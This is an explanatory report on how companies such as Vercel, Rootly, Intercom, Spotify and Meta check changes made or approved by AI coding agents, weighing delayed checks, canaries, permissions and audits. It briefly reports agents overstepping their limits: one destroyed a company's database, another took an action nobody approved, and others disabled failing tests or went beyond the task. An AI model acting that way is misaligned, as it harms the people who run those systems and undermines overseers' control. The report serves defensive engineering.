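A repair is also a change, so it can cause a regression. Suppose an agent stops duplicate orders by refusing to order the same product twice in one week. The next check finds no duplicates, but a few days later a popular product sells out for the second time that week and the agent doesn't reorder it. LangChain's repair agent leaves its fixes for a person to review, and in Tayebati and colleagues' harness a new rule stays provisional until it passes a test. A repair that goes live without review needs at least its own delayed check,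 timed to catch the faults it is likely to cause.

The choice of rollback target matters especially for a repair, because the previous version is the faulty one. If the repair fails, automatically rolling back to that version would bring back the duplicate orders.

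## Working without human review: what the delayed check adds to other safeguards

At Vercel, a company that hosts websites, an AI agent now approves and merges 58 percent of the pull requests in its largest code repository without a human reviewer (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). The average time from "ready for review" to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

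The repository holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Human approval had often been a formality. More than half of the requests passed without any comments, and reviewers approved 18 percent in under five minutes.

### How Vercel decides what a person must read

A language model reads each request's title, description and diff, quotes lines of the diff as evidence, and then labels the request high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high-risk and always need human review. The agent can approve low-risk changes by itself, including styling, documentation, tests, refactoring (rearranging code without changing what it does) and features that are still switched off.

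Two fixed rules override the model. A person must review any request that changes 100 or more files, and any that touches certain protected parts of the code. First-time contributors never get automatic approval, and if the model returns an invalid answer, the request goes to a person.

Vercel tuned the model to label too many changes high-risk rather than too few, but it still gives that label to only 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data-integrity changes. About one in 13 of these changes is labelled low-risk and can merge unread unless a fixed rule stops it. The model also labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. In the shop, the diff for the price service showed only a faster lookup, while the danger came from a price update that ran elsewhere.

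Vercel introduced the system in three steps. At first the labels had no effect. Next, engineers could see the labels with the reasons for them, and could dispute them. The agent started approving changes only in the third step. The usual revert rate, meaning how often merged changes are removed from the code, was 1.7 percent. Before the trial, Vercel wrote down that it would end the trial if that rate more than tripled, to above 5.1 percent, if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if a team turned against the system.

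### What Vercel measured afterwards

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 low-risk requests that people reviewed. Authors could ask for a reviewer and may have done so when they felt unsure, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The difference could also be luck. If two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 requests, both would land in the reviewed group 19 percent of the time.

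The result is better evidence that skipping review did little harm. Phamous and colleagues put the highest plausible revert rate for unreviewed requests at 0.6 percent. With about 230 unreviewed merges a week, that rate would still allow about one bad change a week.

A revert also happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses that remedy. If the shop had fixed its price service with a new version, its revert count would have been zero. Vercel didn't state in the post how long after each merge it kept counting reverts.

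Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and automatically approved changes caused none of them. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled that change high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. A delayed check is therefore useful for changes approved by a person too.

Reviewers now handle about 5 requests a week instead of 13. They get to large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and they raise security concerns in 27.2 percent of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3 percent. However, they approve about 12 percent of high-risk requests after barely looking at them, the same share as before. Vercel sells hosting and AI tools, including the service that carries the model's requests, so it benefits if others copy the system.

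The company tracks reverts, rollbacks and the model's accuracy every week. These figures can show that the policy is failing overall, but not that one change has damaged the sign-up pages. A separate delayed check for each of 230 changes would take a lot of work. One check every evening, comparing completed sign-ups and a few other outcomes with the baseline, would cover about 33 unreviewed changes at a time. If one of them made the check fail, repeatedly halving the list would find it in five or six tests.

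### Judging a change by the damage it could do

Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, used to limit pull requests to a couple of hundred lines. Its *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* explains that the limit stopped working once AI wrote most of the code. Agents produced whole features, and a reviewer who got one feature in five pieces still had to understand all of it.

Rootly now labels each proposed change by what would happen if it broke. A 3,000-line feature can be low-risk if it sits behind a feature flag, changes no stored data and goes to Rootly's own staff first, while a 12-line change to an index on a table of 50 million rows is high-risk. An AI reviewer helps set the label by assessing which behaviour users would lose if the change had a bug. People still review every change, but only briefly if it is low-risk. Each proposal must include a plan for undoing the change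 and making any necessary repairs to data.

Rootly does most of its checking during release. It turns a feature on for its own team, then for a few customers, then for 10 percent, then for everyone, and switches the feature flag off if something breaks. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes a fault that no one reading the diff would have caught. While Rootly was moving to a new feature-flag system, an agent switched the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, but a feature in the staging environment stayed broken for hours.

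Rousseau, Rootly's chief technology officer, concludes that an hour spent on detection and rollback is worth more than an hour spent on faster review, but adds, "I won't claim it works yet." He expects to catch regressions within minutes, which works better for crashes and rising error rates than for faults triggered later. The shop's price service would have passed all four stages if they had ended before 18:00. Gradual release limits the harm from a slow fault only if at least one stage lasts past the trigger and a check runs before the next stage begins.

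Intercom, which sells customer-service software, still requires changes to be small. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, its agent approves 19 percent of pull requests without human review but refuses large ones, because small changes are easier to understand and undo. Small changes also make it easier to trace a failed check to its cause. A team can follow both companies by keeping changes small and judging each one by the damage it could do.

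At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, but when an agent ships a change, there may be nobody to do this.

### Spotify's checks on its coding agents

Spotify's agents make the same kind of change across thousands of software components. The company's *Background Coding Agents* describes three ways they can fail. An agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance, or one that fails the automatic tests, which wastes an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can hardly spot it among thousands.

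An agent can't open a request until its code passes the verifiers, which are programs that format, build and test it. The agent can call them at any time but has no information about what they do. A language model then compares the diff with the original instructions and rejects work that goes beyond them, such as unrequested refactoring or switching off an unreliable test. It rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in half of those, so about one session in eight ends with the objection unresolved. Spotify had not yet evaluated the model's judgments, so nobody knows how many of its rejections were right or how many bad changes it let through.

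The agent works in a container with very few permissions. It can read and edit the relevant code and run the verifiers, while separate software pushes the result to the repository. These limits protect other systems while the agent works, but once a faulty change is live, it runs with all the permissions of the program it belongs to.

### Eight safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it catches | What it leaves to the others |
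|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Before the merge | Failures in cases that someone wrote down | Cases nobody thought of; effects of live data |
| Automated review | Before the merge | Errors visible in the diff; work beyond the task | Faults that depend on timing, traffic or other systems |
| Limited permissions | Whenever the agent or program acts | Forbidden actions, which they block at once | Harmful use of permitted actions |
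| Canary release | First minutes or hours | Crashes, errors and delays, on a small share of traffic | Faults with a later trigger; wrong results without an error |
| Delayed check | Hours or days after the change | Losses in chosen outcomes, traced to a recent change | Outcomes nobody chose; triggers after the check |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time | Sudden failures from any cause | Slow losses; anything without an alarm |
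| User reports | When a user notices and complains | Problems nobody measures | Faults users can't see or don't report |
| Periodic human audit | Every few weeks or months | Wrong assumptions; needless or badly understood changes | Changes outside the sample |

Continuous monitoring and limited permissions work throughout, but most other safeguards run one after another, so a later one helps only by catching faults that the earlier ones missed. Suppose that of 100 faulty changes, tests stop 60, automated review stops 15 and the canary stops 10. The delayed check then has 15 faults left to find, none of which produced a clear signal in the first half hour. If it only measures the same error rates as the canary six hours later, it may find three. If it compares prices with the database and orders with the supplier's list, it may find ten, leaving five for users and auditors to find.

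The same holds for automated reviewers. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that an engineer ran four competing review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool. Some of those flags may have been wrong, but a team evidently gains more from adding a different kind of tool than from running the same one twice.

Relying on user reports is uncomfortable because someone has to be affected by the fault first. The reports can still be indispensable, as they were in tracing the decline of Claude Code.

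An audit can estimate how many faults the other safeguards have missed. If a careful reader finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen changes, the share of changes with faults that such a reader would recognise is probably below 1 percent. Because this estimate depends on random selection, auditors should choose some changes at random as well as looking at those that seem suspicious.

### Harm that comes before the check

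A delayed check limits harm that builds up over time, such as a run of orders at the wrong price. If a faulty agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier in its first minute, the check can detect the mistake but runs too late to stop the payment.

Rousseau mentions the company PocketOS, whose database an AI coding agent destroyed in nine seconds. A check six hours later, or even one minute later, would have been too late to prevent that. Actions that a rollback can't undo need approval before they run.

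Permissions alone may not be enough. In another case that Rousseau cites, from Meta in March 2026, an agent passed every permission check and then took a type of action that the system allowed, although nobody, including the person it worked for, had approved that particular action.

The shop can require a person's approval before a high-risk change goes live, or before a running agent takes a dangerous step. The second approval matters for faults like Rootly's wrong flag, where the code was correct and only its target was wrong. For example, the shop could let its purchasing agent order up to $1,000 of goods by itself and ask a person above that. It would also need a daily limit, since 50 orders of $1,000 do as much damage as one of $50,000.

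Changes to the safeguards themselves, including the agent's permissions and the log that records which version did what, also need prior approval.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Prior approval can cover a plan for changes, so a person doesn't have to read every change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. Congress added this arrangement to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022, as section 515C.

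For software that uses AI, the FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will inform users and, where appropriate, monitor the device in real use. The law sets no standard delay for checking a change. It lets the FDA require performance standards for changes made under such a plan, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Monitoring can therefore differ between devices.

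The shop could use the same idea on a small scale. A person might approve in advance that the purchasing agent can set anywhere from one to five retries, with waits of up to ten seconds. The approval would also specify the tests, the limit on lasting failures and the rule that no order may reach the supplier twice. The retry rule with four attempts was within this range, so the agent could have immediately introduced it, and the delayed check would have looked for duplicate orders. A change to the supplier's bank details would be outside the range and would have to wait for a person's approval.

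An outside regulator has to approve a medical plan before the manufacturer can use it, but in a software company, the team that wants faster releases often writes the limits itself.

### Do unreviewed changes cause more damage?

The most alarming figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells a platform for measuring software teams. The report draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, 31.3 percent more pull requests merged without any review, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and bugs per developer rose by 54 percent.

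The figures are correlations, so they don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents. Pull requests also grew by 51.3 percent on average, and developers switched between more tasks each day. Either could cause incidents even if people reviewed everything. The quarters of heavy AI use probably came later for most teams, so growth in customers or stricter incident reporting could also have affected the comparison. Agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests, so the data mostly describe people working with AI tools, not agents that change a system by themselves.

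The findings of one university-led study are less alarming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company. No employee of the company took part in the analysis. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests.

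| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, the company had marked about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. The share of reverts had fallen slightly, and authors did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features.

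A steady share can still mean more repair work. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer had grown 1.8 times, reverts 1.4 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. The additional fixes may be for old faults that developers finally had time for, or for new faults in AI-written code. Without the company's records of reported bugs, the researchers couldn't tell which. Their measures also miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

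The two sets of results are compatible because Faros counts incidents, while He and colleagues count reverts. A team that repairs faults with new changes instead of reverting the old ones can have three times the incidents and the same revert rate.

Other figures also depend on what the investigators counted. CodeRabbit, which sells automated reviews, found 1.7 times as many issues in pull requests written with AI as in those written by people alone, according to Osmani. Intercom found a revert rate of 0.53 percent for its AI-written backend code and 5.39 percent for code written by people, but people may have taken on the harder tasks. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the software company Customer.io, which is compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.6 percent.

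A company could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing which low-risk changes skip review, then running the same delayed check on reviewed and unreviewed changes. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent with 80 percent power would take about 5,850 changes in each group. Even if all of Vercel's 400 weekly pull requests were low-risk, the trial would last more than half a year. Measuring smaller losses directly, such as failed sign-ups, could give an answer sooner than waiting for reverts.

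### How AI laboratories check their agents' changes

At AI laboratories, agents help write the software that trains and runs later agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It also quotes staff who no longer read much of that code, including Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption that Anthropic has reached, in which automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive serve as guardrails and people step in only for exceptions.

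Automatic review can improve on what people did before. Osmani reports that Anthropic's review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests getting a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent. But these accounts concern the time before a change takes effect. They don't describe what anyone measures six hours later, or how often such a measurement finds a fault. The soak periods that Anthropic promised for some Claude Code changes come closer to a delayed check.

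*Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, an agent that searches Meta's code for parts that are needlessly complex or no longer used and rewrites them. An engineer must approve each rewrite, which limits how much the agent can do because reviewers face what the company calls a "wall of diffs". Code at Meta also goes through canary tests before deployment, and engineers watch the logs afterwards.

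Mockus and colleagues also compared files that the agent had improved with files that people had improved, and found that the agent's work reduced later maintenance effort at least as much. Meta can use such a study to decide whether to keep using the agent, but the results come much too late to decide whether to roll back an individual rewrite, so the study complements the log monitoring rather than replacing it.

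Less human review also means fewer people understand the system. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can. Repeated failures would lead to rollbacks and suspend the unit's right to release.

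The proposal would slow some work down, but it addresses the need for someone who understands the system, which a delayed check can't meet. When the check fails at 22:00 and the old version can't read the new data, someone has to choose between a rollback and a new fix.
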